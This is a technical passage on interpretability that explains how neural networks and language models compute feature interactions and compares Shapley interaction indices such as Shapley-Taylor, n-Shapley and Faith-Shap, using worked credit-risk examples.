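A table of outputs shows that two factors interact, but not how the model combines them. In a neural network, interactions come from a few kinds of arithmetic step. The most common step, the weighted sum, produces none. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds the results, so a given change in one number has the same effect on the total whatever the others are. Feeding weighted sums into further weighted sums only gives another weighted sum, so a network that did nothing else would be a linear scorecard, however many layers it had.

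### Switches and products

Networks escape this limit by putting a nonlinear step after the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes a positive sum on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A single ReLU is enough to turn an additive scorecard into the interacting credit model described earlier. If L, C and H are 1 for late payments, high card use and a short history, and 0 otherwise, then

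score = 600 − 20L − 40C − 25H − 40 × max(0, L + C − 1)

If only one of the first two problems is present, the sum inside the unit is 0 and the unit stays off. If both are present, the sum is 1 and the unit subtracts the extra 40 points. Neither problem has a fixed effect on the unit's output, because each changes it only if the other is present.

The textbook example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. No additive model can compute it, because if each input alone raises the output from 0 to 1, both together must raise it to 2. Two ReLU units can:

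h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit counts the inputs that are on, and the second corrects the count when both are on. If we start with both inputs off and switch them on one at a time, the first adds 1 to the output and the second subtracts 1, whichever order we choose. Both Shapley values are therefore zero when both inputs are on. Kumar and colleagues' invented admissions rule, in which gender and department both had a share of zero, is the same function with different labels.

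A network of ReLU units is usually additive for small changes to its inputs. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network computes one fixed weighted sum, so the effects of several changes add up exactly. Interactions appear once a change is large enough to switch a unit on or off. A method that tests only small changes to a case may therefore detect no interaction in a network where a comparison with a distant reference group detects a great deal.

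Other steps multiply signals. In a gated layer, which many language models contain, one signal carries content and another scales it up or down. Suppose the content is 3 and the gate is 1. Raising the content to 5 adds 2 to the output, and raising the gate to 2 adds 3, but doing both takes the output from 3 to 10. That increase is 2 more than the sum of the separate effects, and the extra 2 is the product of the two changes. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) uses the formula 3x₁x₂ as the standard case of such an interaction. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both give each factor half of the product, so each gets 3 whether the factors are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6.

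Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, move information between words through an operation called attention, which multiplies at two steps. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. To update one word, an attention head multiplies that word's vector with the vector of each word it can draw on, giving a score for each pair. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, then multiplies each word's content by its weight and adds up the results.

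Suppose an attention head draws on two words with contents of 10 and 0 and equal scores, so each has a weight of 1/2 and the output is 5. Raising the first word's score enough to give it a weight of 3/4 increases the output by 2.5, to 7.5. Doubling that word's content instead increases the output by 5, to 10. Making both changes increases the output by 10, to 15, which is 2.5 more than the sum of the separate increases. Because the weights must sum to 1, raising one word's score also reduces the influence of all the others.

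### A network whose algorithm is known

Researchers can rarely write down the whole computation of a trained network. One exception is a small transformer that adds numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 is 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorized those pairs early but learned to add the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call such a delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

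The network represents each number as positions on several circles, using sines and cosines at five frequencies. If w is one of the frequencies, a multiple of 2π/113, then adding two numbers means adding two angles, and trigonometry does this by multiplication:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The last step compares the result with every candidate answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)) for each of the five frequencies w. These waves all peak together when c is the right answer and partly cancel when it is wrong, so the right answer gets the highest score.

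Nanda and colleagues found these formulas in the weights and tested them by intervening on the network. A sum of five such cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the network's outputs. Most of its 512 ReLU units behave like a product formula at a single frequency. When the researchers replaced 433 units with their formulas, the error measure used in training rose by only 3 percent. The output layer uses ten directions in the units' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the error, while removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing.

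If the model is the sum of cosines, and an unknown number is equally likely to be any of the 113 values, each number's share can be calculated directly. When only a is known, every value of a + b modulo 113 is equally likely, so the cosines average to zero, just as they do when neither number is known. The same is true when only b is known. The whole output therefore depends on revealing the second number, whichever that is, and each number's Shapley value is half the output. An explanation would read "50 percent due to the first number, 50 percent due to the second" for all 12,769 sums, and for the wrong answers as well as the right one. This division is correct, but the entire output is interaction, and the percentages would not distinguish 100 + 50 from 3 + 4.

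*A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions* (Enouen and Liu, 2026) separates traditional methods, which look for the inputs that contributed to a prediction, from mechanistic ones, which look for how the network made it. For clock addition, traditional methods always give the same answer, so all the information is in the mechanistic one. But the networks that researchers understand this well are small, and Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a great deal of manual work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic research, still presents grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely tracked a mechanism through training.

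Later researchers have disputed where the multiplication happens. One group argued in 2023 that some of these transformers are "clocks", which multiply the sines and cosines using attention, and others are "pizzas", which only add the two positions before the ReLU units. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined both kinds, including two trained networks that the earlier group had published. In both kinds, the ReLU units receive the sum of a wave that depends on a and another that depends on b. Two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation in what a group of units received, and the pattern matched the addition of two points on a circle. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

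This moves the interaction from the attention layer to the ReLU units without removing it. The reason is easiest to see for a unit that squares its input:

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² = cos²(wa + φ) + cos²(wb + φ) + 2 cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + φ)

The last term is a product of the two inputs, although the unit received only their sum. The shift φ differs between units. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse squaring units in theory and train ReLU units on a 23-hour clock in their experiments. Each trained unit settles on one frequency and gives a noisy answer, but the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, so the noise cancels when the units' outputs are added. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU units with random shifts give the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of units grows.

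The split is still half and half after this correction. In the squaring version, knowing one number moves the score of the right answer a little, but knowing the other moves it by the same amount.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that clocks do not occur, but its high test scores may reflect its networks' separate weights for the two input numbers rather than multiplication by attention. The test measures how little the strength of the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. The networks, trained on a 31-hour clock, score between 0.976 and 0.990, while the 2023 work reported 0.85 for a clock and 0.17 for a pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a network that receives the numbers separately responds almost equally strongly whatever their difference.

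Such products also appear in larger systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined an image generator trained to draw the answer to a sum. It found that the attention layer contains terms that each depend on one input, and that the next layer contains the products of those terms. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites reports of similar wave patterns in large language models doing arithmetic.

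### What is additive inside a transformer

Transformers also contain an exact sum. Each layer reads from a running total and adds its own result to it. If x₀ is the vector that enters the clock-addition network's only layer, then

x₁ = x₀ + Σ headⱼ

x₂ = x₁ + W_out ReLU(W_in x₁)

output = W_U x₂

where headⱼ is the result of attention head j and each W is a table of weights. The output is a weighted sum of what the original vector, the heads and the ReLU units have written, so one can calculate exactly how much each unit added directly. This sum runs over the parts of the network, however, and not over its inputs. In clock addition, nearly every unit that matters responds to both numbers, and a list of 512 exact contributions would not say how much was due to either.

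Attribution graphs, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), track additive contributions through a whole language model. The method replaces the layers between the attention steps with internal variables that are easier for people to label, such as one that becomes active when a text is about Texas. It then fixes the attention weights, and the factors by which the model rescales its running total, at the values they had on one prompt. This makes the input to each variable a sum of contributions from earlier variables, and each contribution can be shown as a number on an arrow in the graph. The variables still switch on and off at a threshold, so the computation from the prompt to the answer is not linear.

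An explanation that fixes the attention weights leaves out one source of interaction that is still in the model. In the two-word example, suppose something earlier in the text raised the first word's weight from 1/2 to 3/4. With the weights fixed, the graph attributes the whole output of 7.5 to that word's content. But the output would have been 5 without the higher weight, so a third of the output depended on whatever raised the weight, and the graph attributes nothing to it.

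Anthropic took up this gap later in the same year, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The score between two words comes from multiplying their vectors. If each vector is a sum of internal variables, with strengths pᵢ for one word and qⱼ for the other, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ mᵢⱼ

Here mᵢⱼ is a fixed number that measures how strongly the head responds to that combination. An additive explanation of attention is therefore a list of interactions, because every entry involves more than one variable. The sum does not cover the step from scores to weights, since each weight depends on all the scores.

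Shares can also be unreliable when they refer to internal variables instead of words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 such variables with what happened when researchers strengthened or weakened each one. The size of the SHAP value was modestly correlated with the size of the effect, at about 0.26 to 0.28. Its sign had no detectable relation to the direction of the effect, although the weights of a simple linear classifier did, with a correlation of 0.41. This fits the earlier finding that a share does not predict the result of a change.

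### How much interaction do language models use?

Networks can multiply their inputs, but they may not do so heavily in practice. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, measured this for language models by hiding random parts of a text behind a placeholder and recording the output. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, single-feature methods give "never" and "fails" a positive score each. But the two words are favourable only together, so hiding "never" flips the model's output from positive to negative.

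The method rewrites the output as a sum over sets of words:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

S is the set of hidden words, and T runs over all possible sets of words. The term for T changes sign each time one more of its words is hidden, and F(T) is the size of the term. If T contains one word, the term is that word's separate effect. If it contains several, the term is an interaction between them. This is a version of the Fourier transform. When every pattern of hiding is equally likely, the variance of the output is the sum of the squares of all the F(T) except the constant, so we can calculate what fraction of the variance comes from single words, pairs, triples and so on.

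Kang and colleagues fitted formulas with terms up to a given size and measured how much of the variance each reproduced on fresh patterns.

| Task and length of text | Single features | Plus pairs | Plus triples | Plus sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews, 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Judging film reviews, 16–31 words | 75% | 93% | 98% | not computed |
| Questions across several articles, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% |
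| Questions about a paragraph, 32–63 words | 29% | 53% | not computed | not computed |

For short film reviews, an additive model is a fair approximation, and including interactions between pairs of inputs accounts for most of the remaining variance. For the two question-answering tasks, additive models miss well over half of the variance. One of these tasks requires facts from different articles, and the other requires counting, sorting or adding. The figures for larger sets of inputs are probably somewhat too low, because a formula with many terms is harder to estimate from limited data.

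Fitting all possible terms quickly becomes impractical, because a text of 100 words has more than 75 million sets of five. SPEX avoids listing them by assuming that only a few terms are large. It hides words in patterns chosen so that the unknown terms combine into a smaller number of totals, most of which contain at most one large term. Shifting a pattern reverses the signs of only some terms, and the sequence of signs identifies which set of words produced the large term in a total, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy line. SPEX then subtracts that term and looks for the next.

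Kang and colleagues extended the measurement to texts of more than 1,000 words. For film reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX reproduced 71 percent of the variance and the best single-feature method 59 percent. For questions about passages of 64 to 127 sentences, the figures were 63 and 53 percent. SHAP scored below zero on most of the longer texts, meaning it predicted worse than a constant would. But Kang and colleagues note that SHAP values are designed to sum to the full output, not to predict outputs for damaged texts, so the additive formulas fitted for that purpose are a fairer comparison.

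At its main setting, SPEX had to run the model 16,128 times for texts with about ten features and 43,008 times for those with more than about 1,000. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) produced equally faithful explanations with roughly a tenth as many runs. It uses the fact that large interactions in language models tend to come with their parts. Where a set of three words had a large term, for example, the pairs within it usually did too. By the paper's measure, this pattern held more than 80 percent of the time in samples from two tasks. Decision trees find such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX runs the model on a limited number of damaged texts, trains an ensemble of trees to predict the results and reads the interactions off the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

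The shortcut fails when an interaction's smaller terms are absent. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random sets of five features and no smaller terms. XOR has this form, with one term for the pair and none for either input. ProxySPEX is therefore better for explaining models whose interactions are nested than for proving that interactions are generally nested.

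Interactions can point to a cause that separate scores miss. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the combination led the model to respond as if it were the familiar version of the puzzle.

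Butler and colleagues also applied the method inside a Llama model, switching off random subsets of 96 attention heads and recording the model's accuracy on history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variance in later layers. Choosing which heads to remove based on interactions preserved more accuracy than choosing them by separate scores. Some of this interaction comes from the experiment itself, because the researchers compensated for the missing heads by scaling up the remaining ones in that layer, which made each head's contribution depend on how many others were still on. But they used the same rule in every layer, so it would not obviously explain the increase in later layers.

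### What the measurements depend on

All of these percentages describe behaviour on texts that are missing, on average, half of their features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution is faithful only if the model has been trained on altered inputs of the kind used to compute it. Few models have been trained on much text with half the words blanked out, so some of the measured interaction may reflect how a model handles missing words rather than how it processes the original text.

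The amount of interaction measured also depends on the unit. Sarpong and Commey point out that anyone explaining a language model has to choose whether its features are word fragments, words, sentences or documents. If the features are sentences, "never fails" lies within a single feature, so the interaction between the two words is not counted. The film reviews and the questions across articles used different units, so the gap between them is not due purely to the difference in tasks.

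There is less evidence that the interactions match human reasoning. On questions that span several articles, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that people marked which passages were necessary but not how these combine, so agreement with them does not validate the interactions. The paper also notes that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets.

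The claim that networks use few interactions also depends on how the output is split into terms. The computer scientist Quanshi Zhang and his colleagues write the output as a sum of terms that each contribute only when every word in a set is present. In 2024 they proved that few of these terms are large if the output changes smoothly enough as words are hidden. In related work, they report that, after an initial phase, networks learn interactions among a few inputs before those among many. Kang and colleagues accept that interactions are sparse but criticize this choice of terms because it magnifies noise. The term for ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 different outputs, so small errors accumulate, while the corresponding Fourier term is an average.

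Zhang's formula and the Fourier formula can need very different numbers of terms to describe the same function. If a hypothetical function of ten words outputs 1 only when all ten are present, Zhang's formula needs one term and the Fourier formula needs 1,024 equally small ones. If the function outputs 1 only when an odd number of the words are present, the Fourier formula needs a constant and one other term, while Zhang's needs 1,023. A count of interactions therefore means little unless readers know which formula's terms were counted.

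### Models of tables are often closer to additive

The evidence for additive explanations is stronger for tables with named columns, such as credit files, than for images or language. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) cites several studies in which GAMs, some with pairwise terms, matched the best available accuracy on many tabular datasets. For images and language, it describes a large gap in accuracy, which it demonstrates by classifying bird photographs. One plausible reason for the difference is that a column such as income means something by itself, while a single pixel or the word "never" means little without its neighbours.

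They prove that SHAP values can settle every question about a family of models only if no model in the family has interactions. To test whether to trust SHAP in practice, they suggest training a GAM on the same data. If the GAM can easily match the complex model's accuracy or reproduce its predictions, SHAP explanations can generally be trusted.

If an additive model is as accurate as a complex one, the data can be predicted without interactions, but the complex model may still use them. Reproducing the complex model's predictions is better evidence that it doesn't, although this covers only the combinations of inputs that occur in the data. If nearly all borrowers with heavy card use also had late payments, an additive model could imitate an interacting one almost perfectly. The difference would show up only for the rare borrower with one problem and not the other, or when an explanation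 method fed the model such a combination.

An additive imitation can match a model closely overall and still fail for the people who most need an explanation. If late payments and heavy card use each affect 1 percent of applicants, independently of each other, the best additive imitation of the lender's model with risks of 5, 8, 6 and 20 percent captures about 90 percent of the variance in predicted risk. But for the one applicant in 10,000 with both problems, the imitation gives a risk of 9.2 percent, while the model gives 20 percent.

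## What do Shapley interaction indices add?

Shapley interaction indices extend an additive list with entries for pairs of features and, if the user wants them, for triples and larger sets.

We can add a third problem to the earlier lender's model with risks of 5, 8, 6 and 20 percent: a thin file, meaning the applicant has few credit accounts on record. The middle column gives the predicted risk in percentage points above the reference applicant's, who has none of the three problems.

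| Problems in the file | Points above the reference | Part not due to any smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 3 | 3 |
| Heavy card use | 1 | 1 |
| Thin file | 2 | 2 |
| Late payment and heavy card use | 15 | 11 |
| Late payment and thin file | 5 | 0 |
| Heavy card use and thin file | 3 | 0 |
| All three | 23 | 6 |

The last column subtracts from each figure whatever the smaller sets already explain. For late payments and heavy card use, this leaves the same interaction of 11 points as before. All three problems add 23 points, of which the single problems explain 6 and the pairs explain 11, which leaves 6. Mathematicians call this column the Möbius transform of the middle one, and economists call its entries Harsanyi dividends, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a set S is

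a(S) = Σ_{W ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |W|) v(W)

where v(W) is the output when only the features in W are known, here measured from the reference.

The discrete derivative is the same calculation with some other features, the set T, already known:

Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{W ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |W|) v(T ∪ W)

For a single feature, this is the change it makes when it joins T. For a pair, it is the interaction between the two features when T is known. The interaction between late payments and heavy card use is 11 points for applicants with a full file and 23 − 5 − 3 + 2 = 17 points for those with a thin one. The difference of 6 points is the dividend of all three features.

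The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the factors in its set. Late payments get 3 + 11/2 + 6/3 = 10.5 points, heavy card use gets 1 + 11/2 + 6/3 = 8.5, and the thin file gets 2 + 6/3 = 4.

The dividends keep all the information in the table, because a reader can rebuild any of the seven risks by adding up the dividends for every subset of the corresponding combination of problems. But there are as many dividends as risks, so the full list is no shorter than the table. An index of order 2 shortens the list by including only single features and pairs, so it needs a rule for handling the 6 points that require all three problems.

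### The main indices

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined the Shapley interaction index for sets of any size in 1999. With N for the set of all n features, it is

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} ( |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ) × Δ_S v(T)

The formula treats S as a single player that arrives at a random point among the other features, and averages the discrete derivative over the sets of features that could precede it. The thin file comes before the pair of late payments and heavy card use half the time, so that pair gets (11 + 17)/2 = 14. The other two pairs get (0 + 6)/2 = 3 each. For a single feature, the index equals the Shapley value, which already includes a share of every interaction involving that feature. The singles and pairs therefore add up to 43 points, although there are only 23 to explain.

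SHAP interaction values, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree ensembles, remove the double counting by splitting each pair's index equally between its two members and subtracting each half from that member's Shapley value. This leaves main effects of 10.5 − 7 − 1.5 = 2 for late payments, 8.5 − 7 − 1.5 = 0 for heavy card use, and 4 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 1 for the thin file. The main effects and pair indices now sum to 23.

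Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extend this correction to any order. Their n-Shapley values, also known as k-SII, are

Φₖ(S) = Σ B_|K| × I(S ∪ K)

where k is the order, and the sum runs over all sets K of other features with |K| ≤ k − |S|. The weights are the Bernoulli numbers B₀ = 1, B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0 and so on, which make the list sum to the output at every order. Order 1 gives the Shapley values and order 2 gives the SHAP interaction values. When the order equals the number of features, the formula returns the dividends. For late payments at order 3, it gives 10.5 − (14 + 3)/2 + 6/6 = 3.

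Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, take a different route. Sets smaller than the chosen order k simply get their dividends, and sets of exactly k features absorb everything that is left:

I(S) = (k/n) × Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|), for |S| = k

Here C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n − 1. The formula averages the derivative over all orderings of the features, treating as known only those that come before every member of S. The thin file comes before both other problems in a third of the orderings, so the pair of those two gets (2/3) × 11 + (1/3) × 17 = 13. The other pairs get 2 each, and the main effects are 3, 1 and 2.

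Faith-Shap, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treats the list as an approximation. It chooses the entries E(T), for sets of at most k features, that minimize

Σ_S μ(S) × ( v(S) − Σ_{T ⊆ S, |T| ≤ k} E(T) )², with μ(S) proportional to 1 / ( C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) )

The list must exactly match the output when no features are known and when all of them are. With k = 1, the same regression gives the ordinary Shapley values. At order 2 in the credit example, it gives main effects of 2, 0 and 1 and pairwise interactions of 14, 3 and 3, the same as n-Shapley.

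| Index | Late payment | Heavy card use | Thin file | Late + heavy | Late + thin | Heavy + thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 10.5 | 8.5 | 4 | – | – | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 10.5 | 8.5 | 4 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| n-Shapley and Faith-Shap, order 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 3 | 3 |

The n-Shapley and Faith-Shap lists stop matching once four features interact. If four features add one point only when all are present, n-Shapley of order 2 gives each of the six pairs 1/3 and each feature −1/4, while Faith-Shap gives each pair 3/10 and each feature −1/5.

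### Why the indices disagree

Heavy card use alone raises the risk by 1 point. That is its main effect under Shapley-Taylor, but under n-Shapley and Faith-Shap its main effect is zero. The model, applicant, reference and value function are the same for all three indices, so even a single feature's main effect depends on the index.

The indices differ only in how they divide the 6 points that require all three problems. Shapley-Taylor assigns 2 of them to each pair. The other two indices assign 3 to each pair, for a total of 9, and then subtract 1 from each main effect to bring the total back to 6. Their main effects therefore don't equal the effect of each problem occurring alone.

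Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this with the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each input is 0 or 1. Each feature adds 1 by itself, but the main effect under SHAP interaction values is 1 − c/6, which becomes negative once c exceeds 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but its own definitions lead to 1 − c/6.)

Tsai and colleagues explain that Shapley's four axioms no longer determine a single rule when restated for sets of features, so each index needs a further condition. Grabisch and Roubens required the interaction of two features to equal one feature's Shapley value when the other is always present minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. They dropped the requirement that the values sum to the output. Shapley-Taylor keeps that requirement and adds the interaction distribution axiom, which says that if a model's output is purely the joint effect of some set, smaller sets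 below the chosen order are assigned zero. Faith-Shap instead requires the values to give the best approximation of the model.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that Shapley-Taylor can average over feature orders with unequal probabilities and its values will still sum to the model's output. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues write in *SHAP-IQ* that defining a unique Shapley interaction index is an open research question.

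The indices are easier to compare if we imagine that each of the other features is known with probability t, and write D(t) for the expected interaction of a pair. For late payments and heavy card use, D(t) = 11 + 6t, because the thin file adds 6 points to their interaction when it is known. At order 2, the indices average D(t) with different weights:

Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley: ∫₀¹ D(t) dt = 14

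Shapley-Taylor: ∫₀¹ 2(1 − t) D(t) dt = 13

Faith-Shap: ∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) D(t) dt = 14

Shapley-Taylor gives the most weight to contexts in which few of the other features are known, while Faith-Shap gives the most to contexts in which about half of them are. The difference in weights doesn't matter if a pair of features interacts by the same amount in every context, but if the sign of the interaction depends on the context, the two indices can have opposite signs.

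Tsai and colleagues constructed such a case with 11 people working on a task. One person achieves nothing alone. In a group of two or more, each person adds 1 to the total, and each pair subtracts 0.1 through friction. The interaction between two people is +1.9 with nobody else present, because neither achieves anything alone, −1.1 with one other person present, and −0.1 in any larger group. Faith-Shap of order 2 gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the rule's 1 and −0.1. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as if people helped each other. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair exactly 0.

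The example favours Faith-Shap, but a majority vote among three features favours Shapley-Taylor. The output is 1 if at least two of the three are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature zero, and Dhamdhere and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat a majority vote as all interaction. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both give every pair zero. Faith-Shap gives each feature 1/3, so a reader would mistake the vote for an additive model. Faith-Shap is still the better approximation by its own standard. It is off by 1/3 on each of the six sets of one or two features, while Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features and off by 2/3 on each pair.

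A good approximation can therefore hide the interaction a user wanted to find. Shapley-Taylor is the natural choice for someone who wants to know how a problem affects an otherwise clean file, and Faith-Shap for someone who wants a short list that reproduces the model across many combinations.

### The link to generalized additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is a GAM whose terms involve at most k features each, then n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order k all return the same numbers, and these add up to the model exactly as its terms do. In the credit example, without the 6 points that require all three problems, every order-2 list would give 3, 1 and 2 for the single problems and 11, 0 and 0 for the pairs. If two of these indices of order k give different numbers for a model, the model must contain interactions among more than k features.

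Ordinary Shapley values recover the curves of a GAM without interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg trained such a GAM on American census data about commuting and ran the standard SHAP software on it. One feature's SHAP values, plotted against the feature's values, fell almost exactly on the GAM's own curve. In a model with interactions, the points scatter because people with the same value of one feature differ in the others. For a classifier that predicts income from similar cases, the scatter shrank as the researchers raised the order of the explanation from 1 to 2 and then 4, and disappeared when they included interactions of every order.

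They also prove that each value function corresponds to one way of writing the model as a sum of main effects and interactions, and the reverse. Somebody has to choose between these ways, because the model itself does not determine its main effects. Leave the thin file aside, and let L and H be 1 for applicants with late payments and heavy card use and 0 for others. The extra risk is then

3L + H + 11LH = 14L + H − 11L(1 − H)

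The formula on the left adds 3 points for a late payment, and 11 more if card use is heavy. The formula on the right adds 14 points for a late payment and subtracts 11 if card use is light. Both give the same risk for every applicant, but the main effect of a late payment is 3 in the first and 14 in the second. Two people could therefore fit the same GAM with pairwise terms and publish different curves for late payments.

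The usual remedy makes the interaction term as small as it can be. Benjamin Lengerich and colleagues, who published an algorithm for this in 2020, call it purification. They require the interaction to average zero over each feature when the other is held fixed, and move whatever violates this into the main effects. The interaction then contains only what no function of a single feature could represent. The averages need a distribution, because they depend on how common each combination is. If a share p of applicants have late payments, a share q use their cards heavily, and the two are independent, the purified form is

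−11pq + (3 + 11q)L + (1 + 11p)H + 11(L − p)(H − q)

For the earlier lender, where 10 percent of applicants have late payments and 10 percent have heavy card use, the main effects are 4.1 points for late payments and 2.1 for heavy card use. For the lender whose customers have damaged credit, where those shares are 80 and 50 percent, the main effects are 8.5 and 9.8. The factor with the larger main effect therefore depends on who applies, as in the analysis of variance. Purification gives a unique answer for a given model and population together.

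### Correlation that looks like interaction

A list can also include interactions that the model does not contain. Bordt and von Luxburg take the additive model x₁ + x₂, whose inputs have mean zero, equal spread and correlation ρ. With the conditional value function, the main effects are (1 + ρ)x₁ and (1 + ρ)x₂, and the interaction is −ρ(x₁ + x₂). If both inputs are 1 and the correlation is 0.5, the list shows 1.5, 1.5 and −1. Because the inputs are correlated, knowing one gives information about the other, so their separate effects overlap and the interaction term subtracts the overlap. The interventional value function gives 1, 1 and 0.

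Correlated features can also lead a model to learn real interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues examined a random forest trained on 385 records of Boston house prices and found that, in most of the influential pairs, the interaction opposed the features' main effects, raising the predicted price where the features lowered it. They suspect that correlation is the cause. Because they filled in unknown features with fixed averages, these interactions did not come from a conditional value function. The forest had probably learned not to double-count information that two features share. An interaction in the forest does not show that the two features interact in the housing market.

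### What the numbers cost

As with Shapley values, an exact calculation needs the model's output for every set of features. The lists of interaction indices also grow quickly as features are added, though more slowly than the number of sets.

| Features | Sets of features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4,950 | 161,700 |

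Tree ensembles allow a shortcut here too. TreeSHAP-IQ, presented by Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, computes interactions of any order exactly. When a tree tests an unknown feature, the method sends the applicant down both branches in proportion to the training data. Each leaf then contributes its prediction multiplied by one factor per feature. For a known feature, the factor is 1 if the applicant passes the tests on that feature leading to the leaf and 0 if not, while for an unknown feature it is a proportion of the training data. Because each contribution is a product, the sum over all sets of features reduces to operations on a polynomial, which the algorithm updates in one pass through the tree.

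With 20 features, computing all the pairwise interactions takes about 19 times as much work as computing the ordinary Shapley values, and computing all the three-way interactions takes about 171 times as much. TreeSHAP-IQ was about 10,000 times faster than the naive calculation on a German dataset of 1,000 loans with 20 features, but barely faster on data with eight features. For one German applicant, the amount of credit strongly affected the prediction only in combination with other features, pushing it one way with the instalment rate and the other way with the length of the loan. Interactions among five features were weak, and those among six or seven were virtually absent. However, the method splits applicants in proportion to the training data, which is related to the conditional value function, so some of these interactions may reflect correlations between features.

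Other models usually require sampling. Tsai and colleagues counted the model runs needed to estimate pairwise interactions to a fixed precision. For a bank marketing model with 17 features, Faith-Shap took 894 runs, Shapley-Taylor 7,368 and the Shapley interaction index 10,422, compared with 131,072 for an exact calculation. Part of the difference between the indices comes from the sampling method, since Faith-Shap's regression uses every run to estimate every entry and the older methods do not. Fumagalli and colleagues reuse runs in the same way for the other indices by rewriting each index as a weighted sum of model outputs in which only the weights differ between entries.

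Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues collected these methods in *shapiq*, a free software library that computes 20 indices and related quantities. They compared the estimators on 100 tasks and found that none was best overall. Regression methods did best at explaining single predictions, while methods that sample sets of each size separately did best at tasks such as valuing training data, where a set's worth depends largely on its size.

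Exact calculation has also improved. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) computed Faith-Shap for 20 features in under 10 seconds, up to 280 times faster than a baseline method and with up to 290 times less memory. Faith-Shap's correction to each dividend depends only on the sizes of the sets involved, so the algorithm can process one feature at a time while keeping two running counts, a structure called a tensor train. But it starts from a complete table of the model's outputs. For 20 features, that table has about a million entries, and each may require many runs of the model.

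Going further requires structure in the problem. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses causal diagrams, in which fixing one variable can make others irrelevant to the outcome. Many sets of variables then have the same value, which needs to be computed only once. The method also extends to interaction indices.

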